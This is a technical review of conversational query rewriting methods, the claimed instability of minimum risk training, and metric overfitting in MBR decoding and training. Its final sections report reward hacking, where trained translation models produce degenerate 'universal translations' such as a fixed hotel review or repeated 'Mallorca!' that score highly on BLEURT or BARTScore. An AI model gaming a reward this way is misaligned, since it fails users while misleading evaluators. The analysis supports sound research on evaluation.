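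On QReCC, most of IterCQR's advantage came from questions that stayed on topic. When the gold passage came from a document already used in the conversation, IterCQR had a keyword score of 54.4, compared with 44.4 for CONQRR trained only on its search reward. When the passage came from a new document, IterCQR scored 24.9, about the same as CONQRR and well below the 31.8 of human rewrites. IterCQR therefore behaves partly as if it used the whole conversation as the query. On TopiOCQA, however, its dense MRR was higher for questions that changed the topic.

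Jang and colleagues also tested each model on the dataset it had not trained on.

| Test set | Search | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Dense | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| QReCC | Keyword | 46.7 | 44.9 |
| TopiOCQA | Dense | 26.3 | 17.8 |
| TopiOCQA | Keyword | 16.5 | 13.7 |

Training on TopiOCQA transferred well to QReCC, where the model's keyword score was slightly higher than that of ConvGQR, which had trained on QReCC. When the model was trained on QReCC and tested on TopiOCQA, its dense score was 17.8, no better than that of the model that had only imitated GPT-3.5's rewrites of TopiOCQA questions.

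### Comparison with self-critical training

To compare minimum risk training with CONQRR's method, Jang and colleagues trained the same starting model for one round with each. Self-critical training drew its rewrites by top-$k$ sampling, with $k$ set to 20 or 50. These are the MRR scores on TopiOCQA:

| Training | Dense | Keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training, beam search | 22.5 | 16.4 |
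| Self-critical training, top-20 sampling | 20.6 | 13.9 |
| Self-critical training, top-50 sampling | 19.9 | 14.4 |

Minimum risk training did better in both kinds of search. This is good evidence for the full training setup but weak evidence for the loss itself, because the experiment also changed how candidates were generated. Beam search may have produced better candidates, in which case self-critical training might have done as well with the same list. The paper also does not state whether both methods used the cosine as the reward.

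Between the first round and the fifteenth, the dense score rose from 22.5 to 26.3, while the keyword score rose only from 16.4 to 16.5. Nearly all of the keyword gain came from the single round of minimum risk training, and the later rounds helped only with ANCE, the search model that supplied the reward.

### What the signal assumes

**Every training question needs a gold passage.** Most real conversations have no marked passages, and marking them takes annotators who understand both the conversation and its subject. Even in the research dataset QReCC, about half of the test questions have no valid gold passage, and the standard evaluation leaves them out. IterCQR can work with fewer labels, though. With half of the TopiOCQA training data, its dense retrieval score fell only from 26.3 to 25.2, and with a fifth it fell to 20.4.

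The labels can also be biased. In keyword search on QReCC, human rewrites put the gold passage in the top 10 for 62.6% of questions and in the top 100 for 98.5%. The top-100 figure may be so high because the labels came from searching with those same rewrites, as CONQRR's training targets did.

**The encoder has to score queries accurately.** ANCE's weights are frozen, so training reinforces any errors in how it scores rewrites. The best rewrite may also depend on the search engine. *DVCQR* (Li, Tu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to write two queries for each question, because keyword search benefits from distinctive words and dense search from a complete statement of the meaning. It reports that a single rewrite often receives conflicting training signals from the two kinds of search.

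**Similarity has to track rank.** The reward depends only on the query's similarity to the gold passage, but that passage's rank also depends on the query's similarity to every other passage. Suppose one rewrite has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the gold passage and at most 0.89 with any other, so the gold passage ranks first. A second rewrite has a similarity of 0.93 with the gold passage but 0.94 with ten similar passages, so it gets a higher reward even though the gold passage ranks eleventh. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, average similarity and retrieval performance both rose sharply in the first round, so the two were at least related. Later sections cover inflated similarity scores and rewards based on rank.

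### Training without gold passages

Several methods don't need annotated passages. DualReform, which Kim, Lee and colleagues presented in *Breaking the Reference Bottleneck via Learning to Rewrite Conversational Queries* (ICML 2026), infers a substitute from the recorded response. The response often contains the same facts as the right passage, so searching with the response as the query can find a suitable passage.

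Responses can depend on context as much as questions do. In the poster's example, someone asks what *Moby-Dick* is about and the response is "A story of a whale". A search for that phrase returns a passage about whales as mammals. DualReform therefore first uses its rewriting model to add the novel's title and Herman Melville's name to the response. It then trains the model to prefer rewrites that retrieve the inferred passage. As the model improves, it can also write better responses for the next search.

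Kim and colleagues report that DualReform reaches 96.9% to 99.1% of the retrieval accuracy that the same training achieves with real gold passages. If this holds on other data, the need for annotation is a much smaller obstacle. The method still needs correct responses, because searching with an incorrect response may find a passage that supports the error. It also trains on preference pairs, so the result does not show that inferred passages would work equally well with IterCQR's cosine reward.

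*Adaptive Query Rewriting* had already eliminated the need for passage labels in 2024. Its method, AdaQR, retrieves several passages with each candidate rewrite and measures how probable they make the recorded answer. It then trains the rewriting model to prefer rewrites whose passages make the answer more probable.

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search*, score rewrites without gold passages or recorded answers. A language model writes several candidates, and each one's score is its average agreement with the others. The three measures of agreement are the similarity of the rewrites (plus a bonus for length), the overlap between the passages they retrieve, and the similarity of the responses generated from them. The highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites form a preference pair.

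This is essentially MBR decoding used to label training data, and like MBR decoding it can favor mistakes that many candidates share. The choice of utility also matters, since on TopiOCQA the rankings based on rewrites had a correlation of only 0.36 with those based on retrieved passages. The trained model writes one query for each of the three kinds of agreement and searches with the three joined.

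### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems score far higher than IterCQR on both datasets. *ConvSearch-R1* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a three-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the gold passage's rank. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for an agent that searches, reads the top five passages and rewrites its query, up to five times. *CompCQR* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini without training. The table gives MRR with ANCE for dense search and BM25 for keyword search.

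| System | Model | TopiOCQA, dense | TopiOCQA, keyword | QReCC, dense | QReCC, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterCQR | T5-base | 26.3 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 46.7 |
| ConvSearch-R1 | Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 55.9 |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 41.4 | 30.6 | 48.7 | 57.4 |
| CompCQR | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.7 | 41.3 | 61.5 | 67.0 |
| Coelho and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 44.0 | 41.4 | 47.0 | 57.2 |

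These systems differ from IterCQR in much more than the reward. Their models are at least ten times larger than T5-base, where the size is known, and some send several queries per question. CompCQR sends the most. It calls a language model twice to get a rewrite, a likely answer, a follow-up question and an answer to that question. It then combines these four texts and the original question in every possible selection and order, which makes 325 queries. It merges the search results, and the language model moves the passage most likely to contain the answer to the top. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this last step alone raised the dense TopiOCQA score from 37.8 to 42.3, so part of CompCQR's lead comes from reordering the search results.

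Zhu and colleagues found that their method still beat the best earlier systems in dense search on TopiOCQA with a model of only half a billion parameters, so model size doesn't fully explain its advantage. The method also transferred better than IterCQR. After training on QReCC, their Llama model scored 36.8 in dense search on TopiOCQA, about twice IterCQR's 17.8.

Coelho and colleagues trained their agent only with keyword search, yet on TopiOCQA it did better with dense search, reaching 51.0 with a newer embedding model. Rewriting for one search engine can therefore help with another, although on QReCC the agent did best with keyword search. Its last query is usually an invented passage that might answer the question, written with vocabulary from the passages it has just read. IterCQR's added descriptions also made the query look more like the text it should find, but to a lesser degree.

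Coelho and colleagues suggest that QReCC is closer to saturation than TopiOCQA, since fairly simple methods already score above 50 in keyword search. But CompCQR, published a month earlier, scored 67.0, almost ten points above their result. Rewriting may also not be the best approach for every conversation. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) trains the search model to read the conversation directly and finds that rewriting can worsen results on QReCC. This fits the strong scores on QReCC from searching with the whole conversation when the topic stayed the same.

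## The evidence that training on this signal is unstable

In *ADACQR*, Lai, Wu and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) introduced a query rewriter of the same name, partly to avoid what they call the "high complexity and instability inherent in MBR". They use "MBR" to mean IterCQR's minimum risk training, which rewards a rewrite by its cosine similarity to the gold passage. AdaCQR instead uses a ranking loss, which trains the model to make better rewrites more probable than worse ones.

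Calling the instability "inherent" is a strong claim, because it attributes the problem to the method rather than to one experiment. Lai and colleagues do not specify whether "unstable" means that repeated runs may give very different results, that scores may swing or collapse during a run, or that a small change in the settings may ruin the outcome. Each of these would need different evidence.

### Where the claim comes from

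Lai and colleagues support the claim with citations, mainly to IterCQR and to Finkelstein and colleagues. Finkelstein and colleagues called training "unstable and expensive" in reference to the translation experiments of Shen and colleagues, but those experiments do not support the remark. Shen and colleagues reported only slight oscillations. They also mention that training can start from random weights, although it then takes much longer to converge.

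The closest thing to instability in Shen and colleagues' results is sensitivity to the sharpness parameter. Finkelstein and colleagues may have had a different problem in mind. They point out that the model generating the candidates changes during minimum risk training, whereas their own method uses training data from a fixed model. A changing model could feed errors back into training, but they give no example of this.

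Even if Finkelstein and colleagues are right about the translation experiments, their remark is not evidence about semantic-similarity rewards, because Shen and colleagues trained on BLEU, TER and NIST, which all compare words rather than meanings.

Lai and colleagues also mention "stability issues when using reinforcement learning" and again cite IterCQR, which used reinforcement learning only as a comparison. In an appendix, they say the ranking loss "is more stable during training" than the methods of CONQRR and IterCQR. For this they cite *BRIO*, a 2022 paper on summarisation by Liu and colleagues, from which AdaCQR takes its ranking loss. *BRIO* appeared a year before IterCQR, so it cannot have compared the loss with IterCQR's method. Of the works they cite on stability, only IterCQR tested minimum risk training with a similarity reward.

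### What minimum risk training costs

The complaint about complexity has better support, at least if it refers to computing time. Jang and colleagues report that, on one A6000 graphics card, a pass through the training data took about five hours with minimum risk training and 40 minutes with training on the single best candidate. Minimum risk training has to recompute the probabilities of all ten candidates at every update, while best-candidate training processes only one.

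Lai and colleagues' comparison of training lengths is less reliable. They say IterCQR needs "7-10 epochs" (passes through the training data) and AdaCQR needs three to five. IterCQR's schedule had five rounds on QReCC and 15 on TopiOCQA, with two passes in the first round. If every later round made one pass, the totals would be six and 16, both outside that range. The implementation details in IterCQR's first preprint don't include the number of rounds or passes, so it is unclear where the range came from. AdaCQR's own listed settings are ten passes of ordinary training followed by eight with the ranking loss.

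The methods also differ in how many candidates they process per pass. AdaCQR's ranking loss compares 32 candidates per question in each pass, or 256 over eight passes. On the same assumption about later rounds, IterCQR processes 34 per question on TopiOCQA, with ten in each of the two passes of minimum risk training and one in each of the 14 later passes.

IterCQR also generates ten new candidates each round, or 150 per question on TopiOCQA, while AdaCQR generates its 32 only once. But AdaCQR then runs each candidate through two search engines to find the rank of the gold passage, whereas IterCQR only computes a cosine similarity. These figures are not enough to determine which method takes less compute overall.

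### What happened when minimum risk training continued

The main evidence of instability is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Jang and colleagues trained one model on TopiOCQA with only minimum risk training and another with only best-candidate training. The table gives MRR for these two models, the full method, the starting model, and the model after one round of minimum risk training.

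| Training | Dense | Keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8 | 13.2 |
| One round of minimum risk training | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| Minimum risk training only | 21.6 | 11.1 |
| Best-candidate training only | 24.8 | 15.0 |
| Full method: one round of minimum risk training, then best-candidate training | 26.3 | 16.5 |

The first round of minimum risk training helped a great deal, but further training appears to have made the model worse. The keyword score ended 5.3 points below its level after one round and 2.1 points below the starting model's.

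The dense score fell by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. TopiOCQA has 2,514 test questions, and with an MRR near 22 the standard error from the choice of questions is at most about 0.8 points. The keyword score fell much too far for the choice of questions to explain it, but the fall could still be specific to one training run, because Jang and colleagues trained each model only once.

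The ablation also suggests that a short period of minimum risk training was useful, at least in this run. The full method scored 1.5 points higher than best-candidate training alone in both kinds of search, and the two differ only in the first round, when the full method uses minimum risk training.

"Unstable" may not be the right word for the decline. The reward came from ANCE, the dense search model, and the dense score mostly held up while the keyword score collapsed. Training that steadily improves one measure while worsening another would produce the same pattern without any instability. When Shen and colleagues trained on TER, for example, it improved from 60.9 to 53.8 (lower is better), but NIST, a word-overlap score that gives rarer word sequences more weight, fell from 8.3 to 6.0. Telling the two explanations apart would require the reward and both search scores after every round,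 from several runs.

Two published queries from the model trained only with minimum risk training suggest why keyword search suffered. In one conversation, the user asks what a series was about, meaning the hospital drama *Grey's Anatomy*. The model's query names the series but adds a garbled list, "Melissa and George and Alex Proy". In the other, the user asks who directed an episode of the cartoon *Ugly Americans*. The query omits the cartoon's name, which the other two models kept, and refers to 1992, although the episode aired in 2011.

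Both queries read like the opening of an encyclopedia article about a television programme, which may be enough to place them near the right passage in embedding space. Wrong names and dates do not help keyword search. Some of these errors were already visible after one round, when the *Grey's Anatomy* query contained a phrase about weekend sports programming. By round 15 of the full method, the query instead gave the correct date of the first broadcast and the name of the network. Jang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such errors were.

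### Whether the narrow range of rewards explains the decline

Jang and colleagues rescaled the rewards because most of the cosine similarities lay between 0.96 and 0.99. Lai and colleagues make the stronger claim that IterCQR needed this rescaling, which they call a special technique, to converge.

To see the effect of a narrow range, suppose three equally probable candidates have cosines of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The push on each candidate is its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The table gives the pushes without rescaling, with rescaling over the whole dataset, and with rescaling within the set of three. We assume that cosines in the dataset range from 0.80 to 1.

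| Cosine | No rescaling | Rescaled over the dataset | Rescaled within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.0033 | −0.017 | −0.167 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | +0.0033 | +0.017 | +0.167 |

The high average of the cosines doesn't affect the pushes, because the formula subtracts the mean. Cosines of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 would give the same pushes. Rescaling within the set makes the pushes 50 times as large, while rescaling over the dataset makes them five times as large in this example.

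Even the size of the gradients matters less than it seems, because Jang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Rescaling over the dataset multiplies every gradient by the same number, which leaves Adam's updates almost unchanged. The rescaling should therefore have had little effect, and the narrow range alone should have done little harm. A constant multiplier would matter if training also included another loss, because it would change the balance between the two, but IterCQR's formula has only one.

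Rescaling within each set instead gives every question its own multiplier. If later training made the three candidates almost identical, with cosines of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902, the multiplier would rise from 50 to 500 and the pushes would stay just as large. The model would then learn from differences that may only be errors in the embeddings.

If the candidates became more alike during training, this could explain why the first round helped and later rounds did harm. Rescaling over the dataset would reduce the influence of questions with nearly identical candidates, though Adam would partly undo this if the differences shrank for all questions at once.

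The code could have shown which kind of rescaling the paper used, but as of July 2024, the official repository of Jang and colleagues contained only a promise to add the code and data "in the near future".

### What keeps the model close to its starting point

Jang and colleagues give another reason for switching to best-candidate training. They write that combining it with minimum risk training keeps queries from "diverging too far from the semantic space of existing queries", compared with minimum risk training alone. This fits the weakness described earlier. The loss does not change if all ten candidates become less probable together, so the model can drift.

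Several features of IterCQR could allow such drift. It omits the ordinary training loss, which Edunov and colleagues and Wieting and colleagues mixed into theirs. It also generates the candidates for all training questions before each round and uses the same list for both passes, whereas Shen and colleagues sampled new candidates from the current model. In the later rounds, best-candidate training has much the same effect as the ordinary loss because it raises the probability of one particular text.

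AdaCQR provides indirect evidence, because its ranking loss has the same weakness. The model scores each candidate by its length-adjusted log-probability, and the ranking loss depends only on the differences between these scores, so it doesn't change if all the scores fall by the same amount. Lai and colleagues added the ordinary loss "to ensure the stability of the training process" and measured how much it helped. The table gives their results for keyword search on QReCC.

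| Weight of the ranking loss (ordinary loss = 1) | MRR | Gold passage in top 10 | Gold passage in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss only) | 43.3 | 62.8% | 88.5% |
| 0.1 | 45.3 | 65.2% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 48.8 | 68.7% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 50.2 | 68.8% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 52.4 | 70.9% | 91.0% |
| 1,000 | 49.4 | 68.6% | 90.7% |
| Ranking loss only | 44.5 | 65.5% | 90.9% |

Without the ordinary loss, the ranking loss improved MRR by only 1.2 points, compared with 9.1 points at the best setting. The gold passage was still in the top 100 about as often, but it ranked lower. Lai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary loss is essential "to prevent excessive model variation".

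The replacement therefore needs the same safeguard that IterCQR's first round lacked. A fair comparison would include the ordinary loss in both methods or leave it out of both. In translation, Edunov and colleagues gained 0.4 BLEU points by adding the ordinary loss to minimum risk training, a much smaller effect than in AdaCQR. The ordinary loss could matter more for query rewriting, where the reward comes from a passage rather than a correct version of the output. The minimum risk loss therefore never involves an example of a well-formed query.

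The weighting of the candidates may also be a cause. IterCQR's formula has no sharpness parameter, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. That is 200 times the value that worked best for Shen and colleagues. Suppose three candidates have log-probabilities of −5, −7 and −9 and cosines of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, so the least probable is the best. Their weights are then 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the upward push on the best candidate is about 0.0003. With equal weights it would be 0.0033, about 11 times as large.

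The second-best candidate gets a larger push than the best one because it is more probable. Jang and colleagues chose minimum risk training because it can take less probable candidates into account, but without a sharpness parameter it does so only weakly. Their code may adjust the probabilities in a way the formula omits, such as dividing the log-probabilities by length. Neither paper varied the sharpness.

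### Similarity under a ranking loss

If the cosine itself caused the trouble, it should also cause trouble with another loss. Lai and colleagues' ablation comes close to testing this. AdaCQR normally orders its 32 candidates by the sum of the gold passage's reciprocal ranks in keyword search and dense search. The ablation orders them by cosine similarity to the gold passage instead, as in IterCQR, and keeps the ranking loss. The table gives MRR on QReCC.

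| Version of AdaCQR | Keyword | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 43.3 | 38.5 |
| Ranking loss, candidates ordered by cosine | 50.5 | 42.4 |
| Ranking loss, ordered by rank in dense search | 50.9 | 43.5 |
| Ranking loss, ordered by rank in keyword search | 51.6 | 42.9 |
| Ranking loss, ordered by both ranks | 52.4 | 45.1 |

When candidates were ordered by their cosine similarity to the gold passage, AdaCQR kept 79% of the gain in keyword search and 59% in dense search. Ordering them by where dense search ranked the gold passage was only 0.4 points better in keyword search and 1.1 points better in dense search. Most of the remaining advantage came from combining the two search engines.

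The ranking loss uses only the order of the candidates, so cosines of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 have the same effect as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This avoids having to choose how to rescale the scores, but errors in the order remain. If two rewrites are equally good and the encoder happens to score one higher, the loss still trains the model to favor it.

These results make it less likely that the cosine was the main reason for IterCQR's decline. They are not conclusive, because the two ablations differ in other ways:

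- Lai and colleagues used QReCC, while Jang and colleagues used TopiOCQA, where changes of topic are more frequent.
- AdaCQR generates its candidates once, from a model that has only had ordinary training. A model that trains on the cosine round after round has more opportunity to find queries that score well for the wrong reasons.
- AdaCQR's loss includes the ordinary loss.

IterCQR's best-candidate training fills part of this gap. It used the same cosine similarity on the same dataset for many rounds and reached 24.8 in dense search and 15.0 in keyword search, with no sign of collapse. The signal alone is therefore not enough to cause the decline. But the full method produced some odd queries. Asked whose song "Alejandro" is, it wrote a query that attributes the song to "Alejandro" and then repeats a phrase about bidding farewell. Jang and colleagues attribute such repetition to the cosine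 reward, which encourages the model to use more keywords from the gold passage.

### Comparing the two systems

AdaCQR's overall scores are higher than IterCQR's, though both use T5-base. On TopiOCQA, AdaCQR reached 32.8 in dense search and 17.8 in keyword search, compared with IterCQR's 26.3 and 16.5. On QReCC, it reached 45.1 and 52.4, compared with 42.9 and 46.7. The two systems had very different starting points, so these scores alone don't show that the ranking loss is better than minimum risk training.

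IterCQR's model was first trained to imitate rewrites that GPT-3.5 had written from an instruction alone. Lai and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 but added examples to the prompt. They chose the questions on which an earlier model's rewrites varied most in quality, judged by the gold passage's rank, and included the best and worst rewrite of each. On QReCC, GPT-3.5's rewrites had a keyword MRR of 36.3 without examples, 39.1 with three random examples, and 45.4 with three examples chosen this way.

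The better rewrites gave AdaCQR a large head start. After imitation alone, its QReCC model scored 43.3 in keyword search, while IterCQR's scored 32.2. Training on search signals then added 14.5 points for IterCQR and 9.1 for AdaCQR. In dense search, IterCQR gained 7.1 points and AdaCQR gained 6.6. These figures do not prove that IterCQR's training was better, since a weaker starting model has more room to improve, but they do not suggest that it was worse either.

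Lai and colleagues also trained AdaCQR on human rewrites instead of GPT-3.5's. This version scored 44.9 in keyword search and 41.0 in dense search, slightly below IterCQR in both, even though it still used the ranking loss and the combined ranks. Much of AdaCQR's advantage on QReCC therefore depends on the rewrites used to train it.

AdaCQR does have a clear strength on QReCC questions whose gold passage had not come up earlier in the conversation. Its keyword score on these was 34.1, compared with 24.9 for IterCQR and 31.8 for human rewrites. Lai and colleagues did not test which part of the method was responsible. AdaCQR's queries can also be up to 64 tokens long instead of 32, which leaves more room for context.

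### What a direct test would need

Lai and colleagues did not train any model with the minimum risk loss in their experiments, and they do not report how much AdaCQR's results vary between repeated runs. Their evidence of steady training is that the queries' word overlap with the gold passage and their cosine similarity to it both tended to rise over the first five passes with the ranking loss. Jang and colleagues found similarly steady improvement over the rounds of their full method, so this evidence does not show that either method is more stable than the other.

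Kiegeland and Kreutzer used minimum risk training successfully in translation, as did Wieting and colleagues. Their results are evidence against calling the instability inherent, but neither study involved search queries.

A direct test would train the same starting model on the same candidates and cosines, once with the minimum risk loss and once with the ranking loss. It would run each version with and without the ordinary loss, using several random seeds for each, and record both search scores after each round. At the speed Jang and colleagues report, three rounds of minimum risk training with two passes each would take about 30 hours on one graphics card.

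## When a high similarity score does not mean a good output

Training can make a model worse if the optimiser is unstable or the reward is flawed. An unstable optimiser makes the reward swing, collapse or depend heavily on the random seed. When the reward is flawed, even a stable optimiser can raise the score steadily while the outputs deteriorate, which researchers call reward hacking. Smaller updates or a less noisy gradient may fix the instability, but they only slow reward hacking, because some bad outputs still get the highest scores.

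MBR decoding can test the similarity score alone because it has no optimiser that could be unstable. Any gap between the score and output quality must therefore come from the utility or the samples.

### Why selection inflates the chosen metric

A candidate's score can be treated as its true quality plus the metric's error. The candidate with the highest score then tends to have both good quality and a favourable error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the real share of the gain in score is

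$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose quality and scoring error each have a variance of 1. The best-scoring of 128 candidates then scores about 3.7 points above the average candidate, but its quality is only about 1.8 points higher. Drawing more candidates raises both numbers, but better quality still accounts for half of the gain in score.

Checking the result with a second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If the two metrics' errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the second will show a gain of about 2.7 points, still well above the true gain of 1.8. The real share of the measured gain also shrinks if better models produce candidates that differ less in quality. With a quality variance of 0.25, only a fifth of the measured gain is real.

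Averaging over pseudo-references cancels errors only when some scores are too high and others too low. A metric that overrates a certain style may do so against every pseudo-reference, in which case the error remains in the average.

### Tests with human raters

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag measured this effect in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They drew 128 translations per text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with many metrics. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better. XCOMET-XXL is a larger relative of COMET.

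| Method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

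On each metric, the best score went to the translations that MBR decoding had chosen using that metric. Translations chosen with MetricX also scored much better than greedy search on XCOMET-XXL, and vice versa, but chrF fell by about seven points for both. These scores alone cannot show which metrics are right, because a good paraphrase also lowers chrF.

Raters used professional-style error marking on translations of 400 short texts for each of six language pairs, which produced error scores from 0 to 25. On these scores, choosing translations with a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy search. Translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse than the greedy ones for Chinese–English, as were those chosen with IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, for English–Malayalam. Both sets had scored significantly better than the greedy translations on other neural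 metrics.

In one Chinese example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller does not "have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation an accuracy penalty of 10. The greedy translation was correct but slightly clumsy, and got a fluency penalty of 1. The wrong translation still had the better MetricX score, 0.26 against 0.66 (lower is better).

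Earlier human evaluations favoured MBR decoding with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency, and modern language models are already fluent. In their test, raters preferred the greedy translations to the human references. When fluency can improve only a little, the metric's errors can outweigh the benefit. MetricX also does not use the source text when it compares a candidate with pseudo-references, so MBR decoding can select a fluent translation with a mistake that many samples share. The evaluation used one language model and one rater per translation, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

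*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examined the distortion by comparing a seven-billion-parameter model's greedy English–Chinese translations, sentence by sentence, with those that MBR decoding chose using COMET. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. In ordinary comparisons between systems, when the difference is that large, people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

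As a control, switching from a seven-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one moved chrF and COMET in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. With COMET selection, the two scores moved together for about 63%, and in most of the other cases COMET improved while chrF did not. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but less. In a separate comparison with human ratings, COMET again overstated the quality of a system that had used it for selection.

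Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues chose Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, the translations' Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Translation researchers have begun to allow for this. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that used MBR decoding or quality estimation, and left the official ranking to human evaluators. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one metric to select translations and five others to evaluate them, and added a human evaluation for English–Japanese. The human evaluation matters most because other neural metrics may share the errors of the metric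 used for selection.

### Remedies in decoding

Combining metrics reduces the errors they don't share. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates separately by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Using ranks avoids the problem of metrics having different scales. A translation that one metric ranks first but the others rank near the bottom will usually lose to one that all of them rank near the top.

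Their best combination used metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including word-overlap scores. It significantly beat greedy search in the human evaluation and was the best method tested for five of the six language pairs. These human judgments are stronger evidence than any improvement in automatic scores. The method needs more computation because every metric must score the candidates, but a quality-estimation metric can reduce the computation by discarding weak candidates before the pairwise comparisons.

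Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, try to clean the scores of a single metric instead. Their method standardises the table of pairwise utilities and splits it into independent patterns, ordered by size:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the size of pattern $i$, $u_i$ has one number per candidate, and $v_i$ has one number per pseudo-reference. The method keeps the largest one, two or three patterns, rebuilds the table from them, and returns the candidate with the highest row average. The idea is that agreement between samples appears in the large patterns and noise in the small ones.

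With only one pattern, the method amounts to a weighted average of the original utilities. Because $M v_1 = \sigma_1 u_1$, candidate $i$ gets a score proportional to $\sum_j M_{ij} v_{1j}$. Pseudo-references that follow the main pattern get more weight than unusual ones.

The gains were small. For English–German translation with 256 candidates, the table compares a baseline without MBR decoding, standard MBR decoding with BLEURT, and the new method with one pattern.

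| Method | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No MBR decoding | 53.8 | 23.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 61.1 | 21.8 | 50.4 | 77.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT, one pattern | 60.1 | 22.3 | 50.6 | 77.3 |

The method recovered about 40% of the lost BLEU but lowered BLEURT by one point. With COMET as the utility and two patterns, COMET rose by 0.17 and BLEU barely changed. The method did not help when BLEU was the utility. Soetedjo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating agreement from noise in word-overlap scores.

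If a metric overrates one candidate against every pseudo-reference, it adds the same amount to every score in that candidate's row. The algebra suggests that the method may keep this error because it forms a simple pattern. The method can remove erratic scores for particular pairs, but correcting a bias toward fluent mistakes across all comparisons requires a different metric or access to the source text.

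The results of Soetedjo and colleagues do not support their further claim that larger searches make overfitting worse. They kept the number of candidates fixed and raised the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 256. With BLEURT as the utility, this raised BLEU from 20.5 to 21.8 and improved the other metrics. Adding pseudo-references gives a better estimate of each candidate's average utility, but it does not give the method more chances to find a candidate that the metric overrates, as adding candidates would.

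### Minimum risk training with seven metric settings

Training can exploit a flaw in the similarity metric much further than decoding can, because a decoder chooses only from texts the model already produces, while training can move the model towards texts it would almost never have produced. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues used minimum risk training to look for such flaws.

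They first trained a Transformer in the ordinary way to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then continued with minimum risk training under seven metric settings, using 12 candidates from beam search. For each setting, they kept the version of the model that scored highest on the metric used to train it. The table shows the percentage change in three scores for English–German. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

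| Training reward | Change in the reward | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

UniTE is a learned metric similar to COMET. BARTScore rates a text by the probability that another language model, BART, assigns to it. In these experiments, BARTScore used the source sentence for translation out of English and the reference for translation into English.

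With BLEURT as the reward, the German outputs stopped depending on the English input. The model translated 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences as one of two hotel reviews that differ only in a capital letter. The review praises the hotel's location and staff and contains a nonsense word, "hilfehilfsbereit". The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well against any reference.

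Training on BARTScore produced a different kind of universal translation. On German–English, the two most frequent outputs were both the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times, and together they accounted for 278 test sentences.

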